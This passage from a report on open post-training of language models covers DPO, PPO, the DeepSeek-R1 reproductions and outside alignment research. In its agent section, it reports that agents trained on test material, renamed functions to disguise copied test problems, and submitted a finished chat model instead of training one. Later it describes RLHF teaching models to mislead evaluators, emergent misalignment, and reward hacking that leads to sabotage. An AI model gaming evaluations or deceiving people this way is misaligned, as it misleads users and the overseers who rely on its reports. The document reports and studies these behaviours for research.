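The final 8B model was still well ahead of Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 75.2. The rating criteria may explain the fall during DPO. GPT-4o rated answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not separately for harmlessness. Zephyr's training data also had no separate harmlessness rating.

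The institute reused the recipe for its own base models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a chat model trained with Tülu 3's methods and more permissively licensed data. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) kept the order of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning for a model that reasons at length before answering. They built preference pairs in which one answer was clearly better than the other, and report that DPO improved the model's reasoning beyond what SFT could achieve and prepared it for reinforcement learning. For the version that answers directly, they also adjusted answer lengths in the pairs to encourage brevity.

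Post-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings. The whole project, including the base model, took 56 days on 1,024 H100 GPUs, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Zephyr was cheap partly because Mistral had already paid for its base model.

### Whether DPO matches PPO

DPO's early success raised the question of why companies such as OpenAI still used PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that DPO has a basic weakness in handling answers missing from its data. Suppose a model can give answers A, B or C, and the only labelled pair ranks A above B, so nobody has judged C. The DPO loss depends on how much the policy favours A over B. A policy that never gives B minimises this loss, even if it gives A only 10% of the time and C the other 90%.

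In their example, the reference model never gives answer C. A policy trained with PPO would never give C either, because the KL penalty applies to every answer the policy produces. The example is extreme, since real language models rarely rule out an answer completely. But Xu and colleagues saw a milder version when they trained a small network with DPO, which raised the probability of one unjudged answer from 0.11 to 0.23.

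The table gives results from four groups. Each used its own models and measures, so only the two figures in a row are comparable.

| Group | Measure | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Summaries preferred to human ones | 61% | 57% |
| Xu and colleagues | Safe answers, Llama 2 7B | 95.8% | 99.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | Competition programming problems solved | 0% | 22.4% |
| Ivison and colleagues | Average of 11 benchmarks, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |
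| Lambert and colleagues | Average in an early Tülu 3 test | 57.3 (length-normalised) | 55.5 |

Xu and colleagues' first attempt to improve safety with DPO reached a safety rate of only 55.4%, because the supervised model had learned from different data and its answers did not resemble those in the preference pairs. Training that model on safe answers from the preference dataset before applying DPO raised the rate to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%. The resulting model was less helpful than the PPO one. Xu and colleagues also tried DPO in rounds, generating new answers each time and labelling them with a reward model. This reached 99.9% but reintroduced much of the process that DPO was meant to remove.

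The gap between DPO and PPO was widest in programming. DPO trained the model on a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs, and it ended up writing meaningless code. PPO trained the model on its own programs, using test results as feedback, but it outperformed DPO only after careful tuning. On the easiest problems in another programming benchmark, the supervised model solved 38.6%, and a standard PPO run with small batches cut this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. A newcomer could easily have stopped at 18.0% and concluded that DPO was better.

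Ivison and colleagues made the most even comparison of PPO and DPO, using the same starting model and labelled data for both. Across five datasets PPO led by an average of 0.7 points, with its largest gain in programming. Almost all of its 2.3-point average lead on safety came from the Chatbot Arena votes, where it lowered safety scores less than DPO did. On the other four datasets the safety scores differed by less than a point. The choice of dataset had a much larger effect than PPO's overall lead, with 9.5 points between the best and worst datasets under DPO alone.

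Later in Tülu 3's development, Lambert and colleagues ran another comparison and found that PPO performed only slightly worse than DPO. PPO took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took four hours on one, a fourteenth of the machine time. They had not tuned the reward model and accepted that more work might have put PPO ahead. But a group with a limited budget could spend the same money on many more DPO experiments or on better data.

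By late 2025 DPO was the most widely adopted preference-based method, according to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, recommends DPO when the preference data is high-quality and varied, and PPO, at four to eight times the training cost, when the data covers too little or the model needs to explore beyond it. For most users, however, its first choice is SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference model. In the early Tülu 3 test, SimPO scored at most 52.9, lower than the supervised model it started from, so the best variant still seems to depend on the model and the data.

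Developers of fully open models now mostly use DPO and reinforcement learning together. They use DPO for qualities that are a matter of judgement, and reinforcement learning for mathematics and other tasks whose answers a program can check. The order varies. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, lists DPO before the final reinforcement learning stage in OLMo 2 and after reinforcement learning in the Swiss model Apertus 1.5.

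## The open reproductions of DeepSeek-R1

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers drew wide attention in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1's weights and a report on its training. Within days, outsiders were repeating parts of the work on small models, using much of the software built for preference fine-tuning.

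### Rewards from a program

For a mathematics problem with a known solution, developers can replace the reward model with a few lines of code. The code finds the final answer in the model's text and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. For programming, the code runs the model's program on test cases, and the reward can be the share of tests passed. This needs no preference data, which outsiders had struggled to get in 2022. The checker can still have loopholes, and few tasks outside mathematics and programming have answers that are as easy to check.

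DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, which its researchers had introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and the trainer compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose the model writes four answers and gets the first and last right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be +1.73 and the others' −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect.

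If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time. GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a correct answer reinforces any bad steps that led to it.

### The case against PPO

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had already argued that language models do not need most of PPO's components. They pointed out that PPO was meant for networks that start from random weights, where one large update can ruin a training run. After supervised fine-tuning, a language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so they expected its updates to be much steadier.

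They tested this by removing parts of PPO. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and training went about as well without it. They also varied the number by which PPO multiplies the next token's advantage, which OpenAI had set to 0.95. The reward was highest at 1, where the value model's forecasts for later tokens cancel out.

Because a reward model scores only complete answers, Ahmadian and colleagues treated each answer as a single action and trained with REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm. Its win rate was 3.2% to 20.3% higher than PPO's, depending on the model and dataset. RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average of the others in its group, did better than both PPO and DPO. In the four-answer example, RLOO's advantages would be +0.67, −0.67, −0.67 and +0.67, which push the model in the same directions as GRPO's.

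Part of the gap may come from how well the Cohere team tuned PPO, since Xu and colleagues found that its results depend heavily on tuning. The Cohere experiments used learned reward models on summaries and dialogue, so they did not show that simple methods would work for mathematical reasoning.

### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists four stages for R1: supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples, reinforcement learning for reasoning, more supervised fine-tuning on selected answers from the model, and a final round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also released smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that it had trained to imitate R1.

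R1's licence allowed almost any use, but DeepSeek did not release its training data. Elie Bakouch, an engineer at Hugging Face, complained in TechCrunch's *Hugging Face researchers are trying to build a more open version* (2025) that the lack of data, experimental details and intermediate models made R1 hard to replicate.

### TinyZero

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, had a small reproduction online by 24 January 2025, four days after R1's release. *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the R1-Zero method to multiplication and to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players given 3, 5 and 7 can reach 26 with 3 × 7 + 5, and a program can check this answer instantly.

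The open reproductions of DeepSeek-R1 started from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 base models. According to the TinyZero project's README, a model with 3 billion parameters learned to search for solutions and check its own work, and others could repeat this for less than $30. At $2 per GPU-hour, $30 pays for 15 GPU-hours.

Jiayi Pan, who led the project, claimed only that R1-Zero's method worked on the game Countdown, but The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* presented the work as a claimed reproduction of DeepSeek's chatbot. R1 has 671 billion parameters and answers questions on almost any subject. Countdown is close to the easiest possible case for the method because its answers are short and can be checked perfectly.

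### Open-R1

Hugging Face announced a more ambitious project, Open-R1, about a week after R1's release. The team planned to train small models on R1's answers, then repeat R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and finally take a base model through the whole multi-stage process. In the comments on the announcement, *Open-R1*, a co-author stressed that the team was not claiming to have reproduced R1 yet.

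Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), the project's README, lists a completion date, 26 May 2025, for only the first of these steps. The team gathered 350,000 of R1's worked solutions in mathematics, programming and science, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate them. The instructions are written for one machine with eight H100 GPUs but do not include the cost of the run. The table compares the result with DeepSeek's own model of the same size.

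| Test | Open-R1's 7B model | DeepSeek's 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.4 | 37.4 |

The two models are roughly level except on MATH-500. Small differences on AIME mean little because the test has only 30 problems. In another comparison, Hugging Face measured DeepSeek's model at 50.8 on AIME, although DeepSeek had reported 55.5. Hugging Face thought such gaps probably arose because DeepSeek had not specified how many answers per problem it averaged on each test.

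This step used only supervised fine-tuning. It showed that outsiders could copy R1's reasoning into a small model, but not that they could produce such reasoning through reinforcement learning at R1's scale. In the narrow field of competitive programming, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions even outperformed R1 on a set of very hard olympiad problems.

### GRPO in TRL and Unsloth

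TRL and Unsloth supported GRPO by early February 2025, so users no longer had to write the training loop. The libraries provided R1's algorithm but not its data or results. Open-R1's GRPO script runs on TRL, and its demonstration trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. The example in TRL's documentation runs for a day on eight GPUs, which would cost roughly $384 at $2 per GPU-hour.

Users still ran into small problems like those in Huang's checklists. DeepSeek's small models come with a template that removes the reasoning from a conversation and inserts the marker that opens the reasoning, so the model never writes that marker itself. This interferes with a reward for correct formatting, so Hugging Face tells users to replace the template. Hugging Face also supplies a script that measures how often a model solves each training problem, which helps users remove those that are too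 easy or too hard for the model to learn from.

### Why R1's method spread faster than RLHF

StableVicuna came out 13 months after OpenAI published InstructGPT in March 2022, and Zephyr came out after 19 months. TinyZero came out only four days after DeepSeek-R1, and Open-R1's 7-billion-parameter model came out after four months. TinyZero could only do arithmetic, though, whereas StableVicuna and Zephyr were general assistants.

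Existing software and open base models explain much of this speed. Pan and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, trained it with veRL and used vLLM to generate answers. They did not need either DeepSeek's weights or preference labels, whether from people or from GPT-4.

OpenAI's o1 model had shown in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could greatly improve mathematical reasoning, but OpenAI kept the method secret. The reproductions began in January 2025, after DeepSeek's report showed that a simple method was enough, so others knew what to try. The libraries do not explain this timing, because GRPO had been public since the previous year and Tülu 3's developers had used rewards from automatic checks two months before R1. R1's weights mattered most to Open-R1, which used R1 to generate its training data.

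Small-scale success did not let outsiders match the leading companies. In a talk in November 2026, Lambert warned that complete, frontier-level post-training was rapidly becoming less accessible because of its cost. He showed estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training had grown from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. Tasks have also become longer. In one Microsoft training run, the median attempt took seven minutes for a mathematics or science problem and 93 minutes for a software engineering task.

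### Coding agents that run the training

Some people now leave the training to a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs over many steps. Hugging Face wants to make TRL easier for agents to use. TRL's developers complain that training is "too often driven by vibes", with people guessing from a few curves and sample answers whether a run is working.

The warnings planned for TRL are meant for agents as well as beginners. The library would also report whether a model is improving, collapsing, exploiting its checker or no longer making progress. In one sample warning, only 34% of GPU memory is in use, and the suggested fix is to raise the batch size from 4 to 16. In another, too many updates are outside PPO's usual clipping range, and the suggested fix is a lower learning rate.

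*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested how well agents could already do this work. Each agent got a small base model, one H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on a single test. The benchmark used four base models and seven tests, covering mathematics, science, programming, tool use, creative writing and health advice. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 began training on 203,178 programming examples and ran out of time. It cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file and eventually raised the model's score from 0% to 37.3%. The run cost $4.62 for the agent and up to $30 for the GPU.

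The table gives average scores, weighted towards the tests on which developers' own post-training had helped least. The November figures come from *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used a slightly later version of the benchmark and a weaker GPU, and gave the agents written guidance and pre-downloaded datasets. The two sets of results are therefore only roughly comparable.

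| Who did the post-training | Reported | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | March 2026 | 7.5 |
| Nobody (base models shown a few examples) | March 2026 | 18.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | March 2026 | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | November 2026 | 27.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | November 2026 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | November 2026 | 36.4 |
| The base models' own developers | March 2026 | 51.1 |

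The base models score 18.1 when shown a few examples, without any training. Much of the agents' early gain therefore probably came from teaching models to answer in the right format. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 this way, and thought getting close to 50 would probably take reinforcement learning or training on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has since passed 30. The comparison with the official models also favours the agents, because they had to improve only one skill at a time.

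In the March tests, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, usually through TRL or Hugging Face's general trainer. Only Claude models tried GRPO, and there was only one attempt at DPO. Rank and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning is easy for agents because it is common on the internet, and therefore in the agents' training data. The tutorials people wrote for one another have probably taught the agents too. Chen, Yang and colleagues argue in *Agent^2 RL-Bench* that existing tests leave agents' skill at reinforcement learning largely unmeasured, because supervised fine-tuning alone does well on them. They designed six tasks to measure that skill.

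### What happens to human know-how

Developers are now writing down practical knowledge for agents as well as for people. *AutoTrainess* (2026) describes reusable instructions, based on human experience, for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation. Agents with these instructions did better on PostTrainBench than agents with only a command line. Stronger models may need them less. GPT-5.5 scored 27.8 with them in Gao and colleagues' tests, compared with 27.2 in the benchmark's official results. However, Gao and colleagues used a weaker GPU, which may have lowered their figure.

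Gao and colleagues trained this knowledge into a model. They noticed that even leading models made beginners' mistakes, such as changing settings repeatedly without looking at wrong answers, or misconfiguring the end-of-text token so that the trained model never stopped writing. Huang and colleagues had warned human readers in 2024 about a similar problem with the end token. Gao and colleagues wrote extra guidance against these mistakes, recorded agents working on tasks from a collection of 281, and kept 324 successful sessions. Fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on these sessions raised its PostTrainBench score without the extra guidance from 13.1 to 30.0.

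Routine know-how is therefore losing the value it had from being scarce. Once an engineer has diagnosed a mistake and written it down, any number of agents can avoid it. Agents are less reliable at research as a whole. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Owen (2026) concluded from early evidence that AI could not yet do so.

People still need to judge whether an agent's result is genuine. In the March tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score but also the most violations. It was flagged 12 times in 84 runs for training on test material, and in one case it renamed functions in copied test problems, apparently to disguise them. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, failed to train a Qwen base model and submitted Alibaba's finished chat model instead. A language model judge caught these cases by reading the agents' code, but a user who relies on an agent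 because they can't write a training script might notice only the high score.

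## Alignment experiments run outside the frontier labs

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and much of it looks for ways training goes wrong. To find flaws in RLHF, researchers compare a model before and after training, read the reward model's scores and change one part of the process at a time. ChatGPT users see only the finished model's answers, but TRL, trlX and open weights let university groups run the whole process themselves.

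### Rewards for longer answers

RLHF tends to make a model's answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of RLHF's apparent benefit came from length alone. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with TRL's PPO code, using LoRA because they had few GPUs. The training drew on three public preference datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of answers to general questions), Stack (upvotes on technical questions from Stack Exchange) and RLCD (pairs of replies that a language model wrote under good and bad instructions).

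"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" sorted answers into groups of similar length and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group. On WebGPT, where PPO had lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. On RLCD, 27% remained, and on Stack, where answers were already near the length limit, 53% did.

Singhal and colleagues then threw out the reward model and used a formula that ignores what an answer contains:

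reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|.

When the target length L is 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens earns 1 and an answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5. The table shows how often each method's answers beat the supervised model's, as judged by OpenAI's models.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| PPO with the length formula, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
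| Longest of eight answers from the supervised model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The judges' possible preference for long answers can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers gave an average length of 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so that the model had to add useful description to reach the target length.

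None of the attempts to stop answers from getting longer worked on all three datasets. Balancing the WebGPT data by length removed the reward model's bias toward long answers but also cut its accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

A company's fine-tuning service would not have let these researchers replace the reward with a formula or read the scores. Without TRL, they would have had to write and debug PPO themselves, which people trying to reproduce OpenAI's results had already found difficult.

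### Overoptimization without a reward model

Some of the failed PPO runs had ended with high rewards and bad answers, a result known as overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were expensive, so they used one reward model in place of human labelers and trained a second on its labels. They then optimized against the second model and tracked how the first model's scores changed.

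DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was unclear whether overoptimisation would still occur. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, a team that included two of DPO's inventors, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained EleutherAI's Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with human summaries. With seven values of β for each method and model size, there were 63 combinations.

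As the models moved away from their starting point, their summaries improved and then got worse. With a weak KL constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked after about a quarter of the data. The results fitted the formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found for RLHF:

quality = d × (a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Quality peaks where log d equals a/b − 1. If a were three times b, for example, the peak would be at d = 7.4, or a divergence of about 55.

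The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, and IPO held up better than the other two methods. For DPO, neither the training loss nor the accuracy at ranking preference pairs predicted the quality of the summaries, so a newcomer watching only those numbers would not know if the summaries were getting worse.

Like Xu and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues blamed the problem on answers missing from the data. They added that labellers who contradict each other about two answers can also cause it. In that case, DPO's loss is lowest when the model favours neither answer, even if it always gives a third.

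DPO is short enough to write from scratch, so the team relied less on a library than on an open model that came in several sizes. They left larger models to others because they lacked the computing power.

### Teaching models to look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked whether RLHF makes models more accurate or only more convincing. They trained Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long passages and DeepSeek-Coder 7B to write programs. They used trlX for PPO, although its developers had stopped updating it.

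For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of arguments about similar passages. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated their human evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

The evaluators were 35 freelancers and 10 students. They had three minutes per question or ten per program, and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

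| Measure | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers people approved | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | up 18.3 points |

After RLHF, the answers were hardly more accurate. The question-answering model invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote incorrect code that was harder to read but passed the tests evaluators thought of.

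The time limits probably enlarged the effect. Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which nobody can read carefully in three minutes. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give a 50% error rate, and the evaluators were close to that even before RLHF. Wen and colleagues defend the limits by arguing that people who rate models in practice are usually short of time too.

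Wen and colleagues also tested a method for detecting deceptive models from their internal activity. It had been almost perfect on a model trained to write flawed code whenever it saw a secret trigger, but it did no better than chance on their own models. A detector that works on deliberately planted flaws may therefore miss unintended ones.

Three of the nine authors had Anthropic affiliations, so the work was only partly done outside the frontier labs. But the models and the library were public, and the team posted its code. The experiment needed a model from just before RLHF and the freedom to choose the reward, which a finished chatbot doesn't provide.

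### Benchmarks for reward models

Until 2024, someone who downloaded a reward model had no good way to tell how reliable it was. The usual test was leftover human preference data, on which labellers disagreed so often that accuracy could not rise much above 60% to 70%. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) assembled pairs of answers in which one is better for a reason people can check, such as a bug or a factual error in the other. A reward model passes on a pair if it scores the better answer higher.

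The team tested more than 80 public models, very few of which were available in December 2022. Many were chat models trained with DPO, including Zephyr. A DPO model can also act as a reward model, with its log ratios as the scores. Used this way, the largest Tülu 2 model scored 97.5% on ordinary chat and 83.9% on safety. On the older human preference data it scored only 52.8%, compared with about 74% for the best conventional reward models.

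*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports signs that some developers had since tuned their models to the first benchmark. The new benchmark uses mostly unpublished prompts from real users and sets each right answer against three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first benchmark.

In one test of whether a high benchmark score predicts anything useful, each of 113 reward models picked what it judged the best of 16 answers to every prompt. The scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87.

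Reward models' benchmark scores were a poor guide to how well they worked in PPO training. Malik and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 with 17 reward models, using the Allen Institute's Open Instruct library. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark gave similarly good results. Some of the highest scorers did worse because their developers had built them on Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 rather than on Tülu 3, although both come from the same base model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise people to repeat the best reward model's recipe on their own model instead of downloading its weights. This is possible only if the reward model's developers have published the recipe.

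Neither benchmark could exist without public reward models to test. The benchmarks are less directly useful for alignment, because a more accurate reward model can improve an assistant's mathematics as well as its safety, and only 450 of the 1,865 prompts in the second benchmark concern safety.

### Emergent misalignment

Other researchers deliberately create badly behaved models to study. The best-known example began as a surprise. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes it along with newer experiments. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no mention of the flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began telling people that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband.

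After training on insecure code, 20% of GPT-4o's answers to a selected set of ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for example for teaching. The researchers concluded that the model probably learns from the apparent intent behind the examples.

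OpenAI keeps GPT-4o's weights secret, but customers can upload example answers to its fine-tuning service and use the resulting model. The most striking result therefore required no open weights or training library. The service gives no access to intermediate versions, though, so Betley and colleagues used Alibaba's open 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder to study how the behaviour develops. They tested every ten training steps and found that models trained on insecure code diverged from those trained on secure code after about 40 steps. They also produced misalignment in the base version, which ruled out the theory that misalignment depends on a company's post-training.

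Emergent misalignment was much weaker in Qwen than in GPT-4o. In 2025, Turner and colleagues produced stronger examples using three datasets of bad advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report that these datasets led to misalignment rates of up to 40%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three models trained on bad advice in the same subjects, and each gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of unrelated prompts. Researchers can inspect the internals of models like these to look for a common mechanism, which OpenAI's service does not allow.

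### Testing the finding in 2026

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained versions of each model on secure and insecure code and scored their alignment out of ten. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both of two runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 and 4.4 points lower when trained on insecure code than on secure code, and Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points lower. No open model below 200 billion parameters consistently became misaligned.

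Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the original team had picked its eight main questions for their interesting answers. The misalignment rate was 20% on those questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

The two groups disagree about whether stopping training early solves the problem. Betley and colleagues concluded from their Qwen runs that it would not. In five of the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment, they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They had no intermediate versions of GPT-4o to choose from, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, which shrank the gap from 2.4 points to 0.6. But when they trained on reckless medical advice, all 12 models they tested became misaligned, and stopping early never avoided this without losing more than a tenth of what the model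 had learned.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to fix misaligned models almost instantly. Most of this effect came from a difference in length between the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly push models into misalignment and back. Answer length had also misled people about RLHF in 2023.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) benchmarked eight open models and found that they differed greatly in how easily fine-tuning made them misaligned. The two newest, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, were the most resistant. Two others lost more than five points on capability tests, so some of their apparent misalignment may just be damage from the training.

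The most ambitious of these projects tried to repeat a result from Anthropic, which had reported in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on the company's own coding tasks also became willing to sabotage work and help malicious users. Outsiders had neither the model nor the tasks, so they needed open models and reinforcement learning code to attempt the experiment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) did so at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and published their code, data and models. According to *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, they used Olmo 3 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, in sizes from 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat consistently but became misaligned only some of the time.

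EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a public collection of programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole in the programs that check the answers. After training on some of the loopholes, GPT-OSS models exploited unfamiliar ones more often whether or not anyone asked them to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

### More experiments, few remedies

Schreiber and Goldstein cite more than a dozen studies related to emergent misalignment from the 15 months after the first report. One came from OpenAI, so a discovery by outsiders had influenced research inside a frontier lab. Many of these experiments are cheap to run. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), another study of misaligned models, every training run used LoRA on a single GPU. This work shows how quickly other groups can now test a surprising claim, though one busy topic can't show what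 share of alignment research relies on open models.

Progress on fixing the problems has been slower. Singhal and colleagues found no reliable fix for length bias, and the detector that Wen and colleagues tested failed. Early stopping helped with insecure code but not with medical advice. Learning that a method fails is useful, especially to companies that rely on it, but models don't become safer until someone finds a better method.

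### Computing power, private recipes and small models

Limited computing power still restricts which experiments outsiders can run. Rafailov and colleagues stopped at 6.9 billion parameters and limited the number of methods they compared. Hosted training has since eased the problem. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, and Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters through Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open models. All four became less aligned after training on insecure code. Researchers who use these services don't need their own cluster, but they can change only what the provider allows.

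More funding would not give outside researchers access to the labs' unpublished training methods. When Golechha and colleagues got weaker misalignment than Anthropic, the cause could have been the model, the coding tasks or some unpublished detail of the training. Outsiders cannot test these possibilities separately. Schreiber and Goldstein could include only one closed model, GPT-4o, because Anthropic and Google did not offer a comparable fine-tuning service.

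It is also hard to know which results carry over to frontier models. In one study, larger Pythia models showed less overoptimization, but in another, larger models showed more emergent misalignment after training on insecure code. Tests on small models may therefore overstate one flaw and understate another. The evidence on size is thin, though, since Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation rests on 13 models and could come mostly from the two most affected. The two newest models in the November benchmark were resistant, which suggests that training matters as well as size.

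### The dispute over RLHF research

Alignment researchers have long disagreed about whether work on RLHF helps alignment. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023). He argued that researchers need a working basic method before they can make progress on harder problems. More ambitious proposals use the same parts, such as learning a reward from an expensive human judge. One such proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person decide who is right.

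Critics feared that RLHF would bring dangerous systems sooner by making AI more useful and profitable. Christiano replied that supervised training worked nearly as well, that companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and that holding it back would have led to a more sudden jump later.

A commenter named Oliver objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had brought an extra $10 billion into AI and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that was easy for anyone to try. He also thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

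Oliver's and Christiano's estimates were closer than their arguments suggested. Oliver put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, of which $10 billion is 2% to 5%. Christiano was happy to accept an increase of that size. He guessed that without ChatGPT's release, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Oliver guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the extra money to go more directly towards advanced AI. Neither had much to base these guesses on. The guesses cover the whole effect of ChatGPT, at least half of which Oliver attributed to RLHF.

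The main question is whether supervised training could have replaced RLHF. Zephyr later got most of its chat score from supervised training alone, which seems to support Christiano. But its example conversations came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, so Zephyr still benefited from RLHF indirectly. A later comment in the thread offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, as evidence for the other side. The commenter thought Sydney behaved too badly to be commercially viable, and Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF.

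Another objection was that RLHF hides problems by training away their visible symptoms. Christiano answered that RLHF makes realistic failures easier to produce and study, including models that mislead the people overseeing them. Wen and colleagues' experiment supports both positions. They needed a full RLHF pipeline to demonstrate the failure, and they found that RLHF had made wrong answers harder to spot.

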